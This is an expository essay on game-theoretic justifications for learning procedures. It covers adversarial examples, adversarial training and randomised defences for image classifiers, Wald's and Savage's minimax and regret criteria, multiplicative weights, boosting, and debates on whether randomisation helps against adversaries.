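# Game theory as a justification for machine learning, and what randomisation adds against adversaries

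## Zero-sum games and adversarial examples

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. Machine learning researchers use it to justify learning procedures by describing learning as a game between a learner, who picks a prediction rule, and an adversary, who picks the data on which the rule has to work. They then show that a given procedure plays this game as well as anyone could. In many such games the best play involves chance, so some researchers have argued that a learner under attack should randomise. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) set out to reconcile theorems that favour randomised classifiers with theorems in which deterministic ones do just as well.

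### Games with a loss matrix

The simplest games have two players, each with a finite list of options. A loss matrix has a row for each of the learner's options and a column for each of the adversary's, and each cell holds the learner's loss for that pair of options. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so a single matrix describes the outcomes for both. *COS 511* (Schapire and Fan, 2006), the notes for a Princeton machine learning course, uses rock-paper-scissors as its example, with a loss of 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a win.

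A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as always showing paper. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws. If the learner plays row $i$ with probability $P(i)$, and the adversary independently plays column $j$ with probability $Q(j)$, the learner's expected loss is

$$M(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} P(i)\,M(i,j)\,Q(j).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows paper loses every round once the opponent notices. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each gives an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the opponent does, because every column of the loss matrix contains one defeat, one draw and one win.

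Matching pennies is smaller still, and most of what follows goes back to it. A defender and an attacker each place a penny heads or tails. The attacker wins if the pennies match, and the defender wins if they differ. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker shows heads | Attacker shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Defender shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Defender shows tails | 0 | 1 |

If the defender has to reveal a pure choice first, the attacker copies it and the defender's loss is 1. If the attacker has to reveal a pure choice first, the defender shows the opposite face and the loss is 0. The duality gap is the difference between the defender's loss when the defender moves first and its loss when the attacker moves first. With pure strategies only, the gap in this game is 1 − 0 = 1, and the order of play determines who wins.

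Suppose the defender now tosses a coin in secret and announces only the probability $p$ that it lands heads. An attacker who shows heads wins with probability $p$, and one who shows tails wins with probability $1-p$, so a sensible attacker chooses the side with the higher probability. The defender then loses nine times in ten if $p = 0.9$ and six times in ten if $p = 0.6$. A fair coin is the defender's best choice and loses half the time. It is the defender's minimax strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

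In matching pennies, when both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever faces the players show, one of them would rather have shown the other. A defender who always shows heads still loses only half the time against an attacker who keeps tossing a fair coin, but loses more often if the attacker responds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues calculate that if the defender shows heads with probability 1/2 + δ, an attacker who knows this and always shows heads gains an extra δ.

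In any zero-sum game, moving second is at least as good as moving first, because the second player can answer what the first has done. In symbols,

$$\max_Q \min_P M(P,Q) \;\le\; \min_P \max_Q M(P,Q),$$

where the left side is the learner's loss when the adversary commits first and the right side is the loss when the learner does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players may mix, and each has finitely many options, the two sides are equal. This is the minimax theorem, and it makes the order of play irrelevant. The common number is the value of the game, 1/2 both in matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors. The learner has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected loss at or below the value even against an adversary who knows the strategy, and the adversary has one that forces at least the value whatever the learner does. Schapire and Fan prove the theorem by letting a learning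 algorithm play the game over and over, which is where the link with machine learning begins.

The guarantee covers only the expected loss, not the loss in any one round. It also assumes that the adversary who moves second knows the probabilities but does not see the outcome of the random draw.

### Attacks on classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "dog" to a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's loss on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that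 an 8-bit image can record, and this changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time.

They explain why such small changes are enough by starting with a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If every pixel shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. They argue that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work on them.

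The budget consists of a way of measuring distance and a radius ε. The attacker may replace an input $x$ with any $x'$ in the ball of radius ε around it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it is the ordinary straight-line distance. The ball approximates the set of changes that a person would not notice, which nobody knows how to define exactly. For the CIFAR collections of small photographs, *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical ℓ∞ budget on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. That is 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit image. This budget is still the usual one. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models at this budget for CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection, on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers.

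The adversarial risk of a classifier $h$ is its expected error when the attacker may alter every input in the worst way within the budget:

$$R_\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\left[\,\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}\right].$$

Here ρ is the distribution of the data, $y$ is the true label of $x$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. For each input the attacker searches the ball for a point that $h$ mislabels, and the expectation averages the results over the data. With ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under a given attack. A real attack can miss a point that $h$ mislabels, so robust accuracy can overstate the classifier's robustness on the inputs tested but cannot understate it.

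This is a zero-sum game in which the learner moves first. The rows are classifiers and the columns are ways of altering the data, although there are infinitely many of both, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply as it stands. A learner who plays a mixed strategy μ over classifiers has the adversarial risk

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\left[\,\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}\right].$$

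The average over classifiers is now inside the maximum, so the attacker must choose one altered input before the draw and use it against whichever classifier is drawn.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the data have the label −1 and are at the point 0 on a line. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and its mirror image answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data but all of the data under attack, because the attacker can move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers answer −1, and move the points at 0 to whichever side the classifier labels +1.

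Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between the two. The attack on the outer points works as before and adds 1/2 to the adversarial risk. At the point 0, the two players are playing matching pennies, because the attacker must guess which side to push the points to. The attacker guesses right half the time, which adds another 1/4. The total adversarial risk therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

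The comparison holds only between these two classifiers and their mixtures. A classifier that always answers −1 errs on half of the data, and no attack can make it err on more, so its risk is 1/2, which is lower than the coin toss's. How much randomising helps depends on which classifiers the learner may choose from.

The benefit of randomisation also depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including its probabilities, and designs the attack for it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give their attacker the classifier's full design and unlimited queries, and withhold only the outcome of the random draw.

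### Adversarial training

The standard defence makes no use of mixing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the learner's problem as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, and $L$ for a smooth loss that training can reduce by small steps. Adversarial training goes after this minimum in three steps:

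1. Attack the network as it currently stands. For each image in a small batch, compute which direction of change in the pixels raises the loss fastest, take a short step that way, return to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the ball, and repeat. The name of this attack is projected gradient descent.
2. Train on the altered images with their correct labels, adjusting the weights so that the loss on them falls.
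3. Go back to the attack with a new batch, since the old perturbations suited a network that no longer exists.

Adversarial training produces one network with fixed weights, which is a pure strategy. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks. Adversarial training is still the benchmark for other defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training, and reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

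### Three uses of randomness

Papers on robustness describe quite different things as "randomised", but the argument from matching pennies covers only a secret random draw at prediction time. The simplest case is the randomised ensemble, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define as a set of classifiers from which the system selects one at random for each prediction. The set is finite, the probabilities may be public, and the same image submitted twice can receive two different labels. The argument also covers adding fresh noise to the input before every prediction because, as Pinot and colleagues note, this amounts to drawing from an infinite collection of perturbed classifiers. It does not cover an ordinary ensemble, whose members vote. Such an ensemble always gives the same answer to a given image, so an input that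 fools the majority once will fool it every time.

Noise can also define an answer that is not random. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies randomised smoothing, in which the system returns the label that a base classifier would give most often across copies of the input with random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added. That label is a fixed function of the input, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so the program uses random numbers only to estimate it, by labelling many noisy copies and counting the results.

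Smoothing has no need of secrecy. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has $p_B$, then no change to the input of ℓ2 size below

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. An attacker may know all of these numbers and the guarantee stands. It comes from averaging, and an opponent's ignorance has no part in it.

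Training also uses random numbers to set a network's starting weights, choose the examples in each batch, and pick which units to switch off temporarily in dropout, a common technique against overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one design five times with different random seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. Each run produced a network with fixed weights, so an attacker who has those weights knows exactly which network they are attacking.

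Adding random noise to the training images also protects a network much less than adversarial training does. An undefended network of this type mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues made with a quick one-step attack. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits mislabelled 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while an adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9%. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, whereas the attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction.

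## What a game must supply to justify a learning procedure

Adversarial training and the randomised ensemble can both be described as play in a game, but that description alone is not a reason to use them. Researchers sometimes use such games only for analysis, working out the equilibrium to predict where a process will end up. To justify a procedure, they argue that a learner should use it because the strategy it plays has a guarantee the learner wants.

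An equilibrium can predict behaviour well without protecting the players who follow it. Where most people drive on the left, nobody gains by changing sides alone, so keeping left is an equilibrium. It predicts what drivers do very well, but it gives no protection against a driver who keeps right. Equilibria of zero-sum games do give protection, because each player's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. In matching pennies, for example, a defender who tosses a fair coin doesn't need to predict what the attacker will do.

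### Four premises

An argument that leads from a game to a procedure needs four premises:

1. The game matches real use. Its losses are the ones the learner will suffer, and each player knows in the game what they would know in practice.
2. The equilibrium strategy carries a guarantee worth having.
3. An equilibrium exists in the strategies that the players are allowed.
4. The procedure gets close to that equilibrium.

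Small changes to matching pennies are enough to remove the justification for tossing a fair coin. Suppose the defender loses 3 instead of 1 when both pennies show heads. The fair coin now has a worst-case expected loss of 3/2, while a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time has one of 3/4. If the attacker sees the coin land before choosing a side, randomising does not help the defender. Even with the original losses and a hidden coin, the defender expects to lose half the rounds, which is no use if a single loss would be ruinous. If the defender may use only pure strategies, the game has no equilibrium.

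Closeness to the equilibrium is the easiest requirement to relax, because a slightly biased coin raises the defender's expected loss only slightly. But if the game has the wrong losses, a proof that the procedure converges does not justify using it.

### Wald's game against Nature

Abraham Wald brought this kind of argument into statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) asked how an experimenter should choose a decision function, a rule that fixes in advance what to observe and what to do about the results. The risk $r(F,\delta)$ is the expected loss, including the cost of the observations, from using the rule $\delta$ when the data come from the distribution $F$. The experimenter chooses $\delta$ without knowing $F$. Wald treated $F$ as the move of an opponent called Nature, which made the problem a zero-sum game.

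In this game, a Bayesian prior over the possible $F$ is a mixed strategy for Nature. The minimax rule is the δ with the smallest maximum risk. Under general conditions, it is also the best reply to the prior that makes the experimenter's problem hardest. Wald recommended it as a reasonable choice for an experimenter who has no prior.

He acknowledged the weak point of the comparison: "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. The minimax guarantee still holds, because it covers every $F$, but there is less reason to care so much about the worst $F$ when nobody is trying to bring it about.

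Wald also saw that the existence of an equilibrium needs its own proof, because von Neumann's theorem covers only finite games and most statistical problems are infinite. In his counterexample, two players each name a positive whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Any mixed strategy puts at least 99% of its probability on numbers below some limit, so an opponent who knows the strategy can name a number above that limit and win at least 99% of the time. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even with mixed strategies. Whether an equilibrium exists is also a question for the game between a classifier and an attacker.

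### The cost of guarding against the worst case

The statistician Leonard Savage developed Wald's theory and was also one of its sharpest critics. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit in any case. Using it costs 10 if it is defective and brings in 1 if it is sound. Now add a free test that gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, for good ladders and bad ones alike. The expected gains are:

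| | Gain if defective | Gain if sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace the ladder | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do what the test says | −1.09 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

A person who looks only at the worst case compares −1 with −1.09 and replaces the ladder, whatever the test result. They would do the same with any test that can pass a bad ladder, however rarely. Savage called this absurd. Manski (2019) recalls in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage had already described the criterion as "ultrapessimistic" in 1951.

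Savage's remedy was to compare each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called the regret, though Savage found that word too emotional and wrote "loss". If the ladder is sound, the best possible gain is 1, so replacing it has a regret of 2 and following the test has an expected regret of 0.02. If it is defective, the best possible gain is −1, so replacing it has no regret and following the test has an expected regret of 0.09. The minimax-regret criterion picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it prefers following the test. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people still confuse the two criteria, even though they agree only in special cases.

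Manski finds the same contrast in medicine. When a planner has to choose between two treatments after a randomised trial, the worst-case criterion gives the same choice whatever the trial data are. In common designs with equal-sized groups, minimax regret is nearly the same as choosing the treatment that did better on average in the trial.

Using regret does not remove all the waste, however. Savage considers estimating a proportion from 100,000 observations, with squared error as the loss. A perfect estimate has no error whatever the true proportion is, so the regret equals the loss and the two criteria agree. Under both, the minimax estimate is the observed fraction moved slightly towards 1/2. This estimate beats the plain fraction only if the true proportion is within 0.04 of 1/2, and then by at most 0.64%. If the true proportion is 0.9, the plain fraction's expected squared error is little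 more than a third of the minimax estimate's.

The criterion also does not depend on how likely each circumstance is. Savage imagines an even-money bet that combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it, although Savage expected any reader to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

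Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954. Removing an option that nobody would pick can change which of the remaining options has the smallest maximum regret. Savage compares this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". Manski replies that the inconsistency matters only if it does harm. When the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some.

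Savage concluded that the minimax rule, even when based on regret, is "at best a rule of thumb". He thought it acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the serious alternatives put at risk, and he expected this to happen mostly where observations are easy to obtain. Repeated play fits this condition well because every round is also an observation.

### Multiplicative weights

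*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) makes the fullest use of repeated play. It begins with the practical drawbacks of computing a minimax strategy and playing it once. The learner may not know the loss matrix, the matrix may be too large to solve, and the opponent may be much less hostile than the theory assumes.

Freund and Schapire's learner plays the same game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner chooses a mixed strategy $P_t$ over the $N$ rows, and the environment chooses a mixed strategy $Q_t$ over the columns, possibly knowing $P_t$. The learner then sees the loss $M(i,Q_t)$ of every row $i$ and suffers the expected loss $M(P_t,Q_t)$.

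The learner keeps a weight for each row. All the weights start at 1, and after each round the learner multiplies them by a factor that depends on the loss:

$$w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta M(i,Q_t)}, \qquad P_t(i) = \frac{w_t(i)}{\sum_j w_t(j)}.$$

The learning rate η controls how strongly the learner reacts to losses. With η = 0.136, a row that loses 1 keeps 87% of its weight. If one row's total loss is 10 higher than another's, its probability is about a quarter of the other's. This procedure is called multiplicative weights, exponential weights or Hedge.

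The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed row in hindsight. This is Savage's comparison with one restriction. The unknown circumstances are the environment's whole sequence of moves, and the learner measures itself against the best single row for that sequence, not against the best row for each round separately. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, then

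$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(P_t,Q_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(i,Q_t) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For 10 choices and 1,000 rounds the bound is about 34, so the learner's average loss per round is at most 0.034 above that of the best choice. Freund and Schapire's analysis gave a looser bound, about 70 in this example. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) derives the tighter bound in a few lines.

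The proof needs two estimates of the sum of the weights. Let $H$ be the learner's total loss and $L^*$ that of the best row. After $T$ rounds the sum is at least the weight of the best row, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$. In the other direction, the sum starts at $N$, and round $t$ multiplies it by the average of $e^{-\eta M(i,Q_t)}$ under $P_t$. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's shows that this average is at most $e^{-\eta M(P_t,Q_t)+\eta^2/8}$. Putting the two estimates together gives

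$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta H + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if the learner moves away from its initial equal weights too slowly, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to single rounds. The best η makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example.

Because the bound grows with the square root of $T$, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on regret per round. The bound grows even more slowly with the number of choices, rising only from 34 to 83 when the choices go from ten to a million. De Rooij and colleagues note that it matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret, so it cannot be improved in general.

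The learner must know $T$ in advance to set the rate. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) describes one way to avoid this, which is to lower the rate as the rounds go by, using $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$. The bound is then $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$, or 48 in the example.

The proof does not require a hostile environment, which answers Savage's complaint. If an opponent shows rock in all 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps to the minimax strategy expects to lose 500. Always showing paper would have lost nothing, so the bound for three choices limits the multiplicative-weights learner's total loss to about 23. Against a perfect opponent, the best fixed choice loses no more per round, on average, than the value of the game, so the same learner loses at most about 523, which is 23 more than the minimax player expects to lose.

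Freund and Schapire derive a prediction procedure from this by choosing a suitable game. The rows are candidate rules for labelling examples and the columns are the examples. An entry is 1 if the rule mislabels the example and 0 otherwise. In each round an example arrives, the learner predicts with a rule drawn from $P_t$, and it then sees the correct label and learns which rules were wrong. The learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best rule by no more than the regret bound, even if every rule is imperfect and the environment picks the examples with full knowledge of $P_t$. The random draw is needed because no deterministic predictor has such a guarantee in general.

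All four premises hold in this game. The losses are the learner's actual mistakes, the learner has to keep only the draw secret, the number of rules is finite, and the theorem specifies how close the procedure gets. But the guarantee is relative to the rules on the list. If all ten rules are wrong half the time, the learner may be wrong half the time too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, call this a "model-relative justification". It shows that an algorithm does well relative to whatever model, or set of rules, it is given. The choice of model has to be defended on other grounds.

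### The minimax theorem from a regret bound

The regret bound is strong enough to prove von Neumann's theorem. Moving second can never hurt a player, so the part that needs proof is that the learner loses nothing by moving first. Freund and Schapire let multiplicative weights play against the most hostile environment possible, one that answers each $P_t$ with the $Q_t$ that maximises the learner's loss. Let $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ be the averages of the two players' strategies over the $T$ rounds, and let $\Delta_T = \sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ be the regret bound per round. Then

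$$\begin{aligned}
\min_P \max_Q M(P,Q) &\le \max_Q M(\bar P,Q) \\
&\le \frac1T\sum_{t} \max_Q M(P_t,Q) = \frac1T\sum_t M(P_t,Q_t) \\
&\le \min_P \frac1T\sum_t M(P,Q_t) + \Delta_T = \min_P M(P,\bar Q) + \Delta_T \\
&\le \max_Q \min_P M(P,Q) + \Delta_T.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $\bar P$ is only one of the strategies the learner could commit to. In the second line, the inequality holds because an environment that answers each $P_t$ separately does at least as well as one that must give a single answer to all of them, and the equality holds by the definition of $Q_t$. The third line is the regret bound. The last line holds because $\bar Q$ is only one of the environment's possible strategies.

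The duality gap is therefore at most $\Delta_T$ for every $T$. Since $\Delta_T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows and the gap does not depend on $T$, the gap is zero. The proof also works if multiplicative weights is replaced by any other learning procedure whose average regret goes to zero, and Abernethy and Zhang (2018) write it in that general form in *Zero-sum Game + Boosting*.

The argument also produces the strategies. In a game with 10 rows, the average strategy $\bar P$ over 1,000 rounds has a worst-case expected loss within 0.034 of the best possible. The proof does not guarantee this for the strategy in the final round, so a researcher who wants to justify a procedure by its equilibrium has to check which strategy the learner will use.

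### Boosting

Boosting turns a method that is slightly better than guessing into one that makes no mistakes on the training examples. Suppose there are $m$ examples, each with one of two labels. A weak learner is an algorithm that, for any weighting of the examples, finds a rule whose weighted error is at most $1/2-\gamma$, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. In the lecture slides *Learning Algorithms From Game Theory II* (Roth, 2024), the weak learner is right 51% of the time, so $\gamma = 0.01$.

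The game again has rules as rows, examples as columns, and a 1 for each mistake. A mixed strategy for the adversary is a weighting of the examples. The weak learner guarantees that if the adversary commits to a weighting first, some rule has a loss of at most $1/2-\gamma$. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do just as well by committing first. So there is a single distribution $P^*$ over the rules such that, for every example, the rules that mislabel it have a total probability of at most $1/2-\gamma$. The rules that label it correctly therefore have more than half of the probability, so a vote of the rules weighted by $P^*$ is right on every example.

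Suppose there are three examples and three rules, and each rule is wrong only on a different one of the examples. However the examples are weighted, at least one has a weight of at most 1/3, so the rule that is wrong on that example has a weighted error of at most 1/3. The margin γ is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If the rules have equal votes, two of the three are right on each example, so the majority is always right.

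The minimax theorem says that $P^*$ exists but not how to find it, and the list of possible rules may be far too long to keep a weight for each. Freund and Schapire therefore swapped the roles, so that multiplicative weights plays the adversary and puts its weights on the examples:

1. Give all the examples equal weight.
2. Ask the weak learner for a rule with an error of at most $1/2-\gamma$ under the current weights.
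3. Multiply the weight of every example that this rule labels correctly by $e^{-\eta}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts the emphasis to the examples that the rule got wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $T$ rules, and let them vote with one vote each.

The regret bound shows how many rounds are enough. The player who weights the examples counts a loss of 1 when a rule labels an example correctly. By the weak learner's promise, this player's average loss is at least $1/2+\gamma$. The regret bound says that no single example has an average loss more than $\Delta_T$ below that, where $\Delta_T$ is now $\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$. For every example, then, the share of the $T$ rules that label it correctly is at least $1/2+\gamma-\Delta_T$. This is more than half as soon as $\Delta_T$ is smaller than γ, that is, when

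$$T > \frac{\ln m}{2\gamma^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and rules that are right 60% of the time, 461 rounds are enough, and with a million examples 691 are. Freund and Schapire's looser bound requires about 3,700 rounds for 10,000 examples. Under either bound, an approximate equilibrium is enough for the vote to classify every example correctly, because the vote needs only a majority and the margin is larger than the approximation error.

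Unlike in repeated prediction, the game here is about training examples whose labels are already known, while the point of learning is to label new ones. Roth connects the two with a statistical argument from outside the game. The final classifier is a vote among rules, and the number of rules grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so the vote is not much more complex than a single rule. Simple classifiers that fit the training data tend to do well on new data from the same source.

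The weak learner's guarantee is also stronger than it looks, because it must hold for every weighting of the data. If the same input occurs twice with opposite labels, an adversary can put half the weight on each copy, and no rule does better than chance. The size of the margin is usually unknown in practice, but AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire's better-known version of the algorithm, does not require it in advance.

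*Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) uses games to find exactly how weak a weak learner can be when some mistakes cost more than others. It starts from a guesser who never looks at the input. Suppose a false alarm costs 4 and a missed positive costs 1. A guesser who answers "positive" one time in five has an expected cost of 0.8 whatever the true label is, and no other guessing rate has a lower worst case. For general costs $w_+$ and $w_-$, the value of this game is $w_+w_-/(w_++w_-)$, and the paper proves that this is the exact threshold for boosting when there are two labels. A learner that guarantees any lower cost can be boosted until it makes no costly mistakes, while a biased coin can meet any guarantee at or above the threshold. With more than two labels, there are intermediate cost levels, and boosting may be unable to get below one of them.

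The follow-up *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) treats learners whose guarantee changes with the weighting. A learner can be boosted if it never raises a false alarm and the positives it misses carry at most half of the total weight. It can also be boosted if it never misses a positive and raises false alarms on at most half of the weight. But a guarantee that only one or the other will hold, depending on the weighting, is worthless, because a learner can meet it by answering "negative" to everything when the positives carry at most half of the weight and "positive" to everything otherwise. The paper also gives a boosting algorithm that, like AdaBoost, works without being given the learner's guarantee beforehand.

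Boosting uses the probabilities in the mixed strategy $P^*$ as the weights of a deterministic vote, so it never has to draw a rule at random. In the example with three rules, a learner who drew one at random would be wrong a third of the time on every example, while the vote is never wrong. Voting is safe here because the examples stay fixed, and the adversary who reweights them exists only in the algorithm and its proof. This argument does not cover an attacker who can alter the input after studying the vote, because that is a different game.

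## What a random choice adds, and what the adversary must not see

Boosting can do without a random draw, and a simple argument suggests that every other learner can too. Suppose the learner's belief about the environment is a fixed distribution $Q$ over the columns of the loss matrix. The expected loss of a mixed strategy $P$ is then an average of the losses of its pure strategies:

$$M(P,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,M(i,Q)\;\ge\;\min_i M(i,Q).$$

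The mixture's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of its pure strategies, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture. For example, if 70% of the cards in a deck are blue and the rest are red, a player who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses blue with probability 0.7 and red otherwise is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

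### The objection to randomising

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that adding noise to an algorithm helps only if some step of it was doing worse than chance. One of his examples is a lock with four positions and 20 numbers, which has 160,000 combinations. A burglar who keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while random guesses open it after 160,000 tries on average. But going through the combinations in order takes only about 80,000 tries on average. Yudkowsky argues that if we know enough to see that repeating one guess is stupid, we usually know enough to find a deterministic method that beats random guessing. He makes exceptions for adversaries and for problems where using everything we know would take too much computing.

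His follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), deals with a case where the standard proofs seem to favour randomness. The algorithm, due to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, is a form of multiplicative weights for yes-or-no predictions. It has $n$ "experts", which can be any sources of predictions, and halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, an algorithm that always gives the answer with more weight makes at most $2.41(m+\log_2 n)$. If it instead picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight, the expected number of mistakes is at most $1.39m+2\ln n$. For ten experts and $m=100$, the bounds are 249 and 143.

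Yudkowsky traces the difference to what the environment is assumed to know in each proof. Both bounds cover the worst case, in which the labels are as unlucky as possible for the predictions. The environment can work out every prediction the deterministic version makes, but it can't foresee the random bits the randomised version uses. If it knew those bits, the better bound would no longer hold. He therefore predicts that the deterministic version will do better on ordinary problems, where nobody is choosing the labels to cause mistakes, provided some experts are right more than half the time. One reader simulated experts with independent errors and found that the randomised version did worse on average. Yudkowsky also points out that a smaller upper bound on one algorithm's mistakes does not prove that it makes fewer mistakes than the other.

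### Beliefs that depend on the policy

The averaging argument uses the same $Q$ for every strategy, which is wrong if the opponent studies the learner's policy and responds to it. In matching pennies, a defender who expects this should predict that the attacker will play heads against "always heads" and tails against "always tails". Either policy loses every round. Tossing a fair coin loses only half the time, so this defender will toss one simply to minimise expected loss.

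Yudkowsky accepts this. The version of the averaging argument he endorses excludes any environment that "changes based on the form of your algorithm apart from its output". He also recommends playing randomly in rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows how you choose.

Often the learner is unsure whether anyone is studying the policy. Suppose the defender thinks there is a probability $q$ that the attacker knows the policy, and that an attacker who doesn't know it shows heads 70% of the time. Always showing tails has an expected loss of $q+0.3(1-q)$, while a fair coin has one of 1/2. The coin is better when $q$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, the defender does better by always showing tails, which exploits the attacker's habit of showing heads.

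In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness cannot help once the distribution of inputs is fixed, but gave an example where it helps in the worst case. A string of $n$ bits contains exactly $n/4$ ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. Any deterministic algorithm must read $n/4+1$ bits on some input, which is 250,001 bits when $n$ is a million. An algorithm that reads bits at random has a 1/4 chance of hitting a one each time, so it needs about four reads on average, whatever the input.

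Yudkowsky replied that "worst case" here really means an adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson agreed, but said that computer scientists do not literally believe in this adversary. He said they assume one because they do not claim to know which inputs their programs will receive. That assumption is debatable for a sorting program, but a classifier under attack faces an actual adversary.

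### Whether to obey the coin

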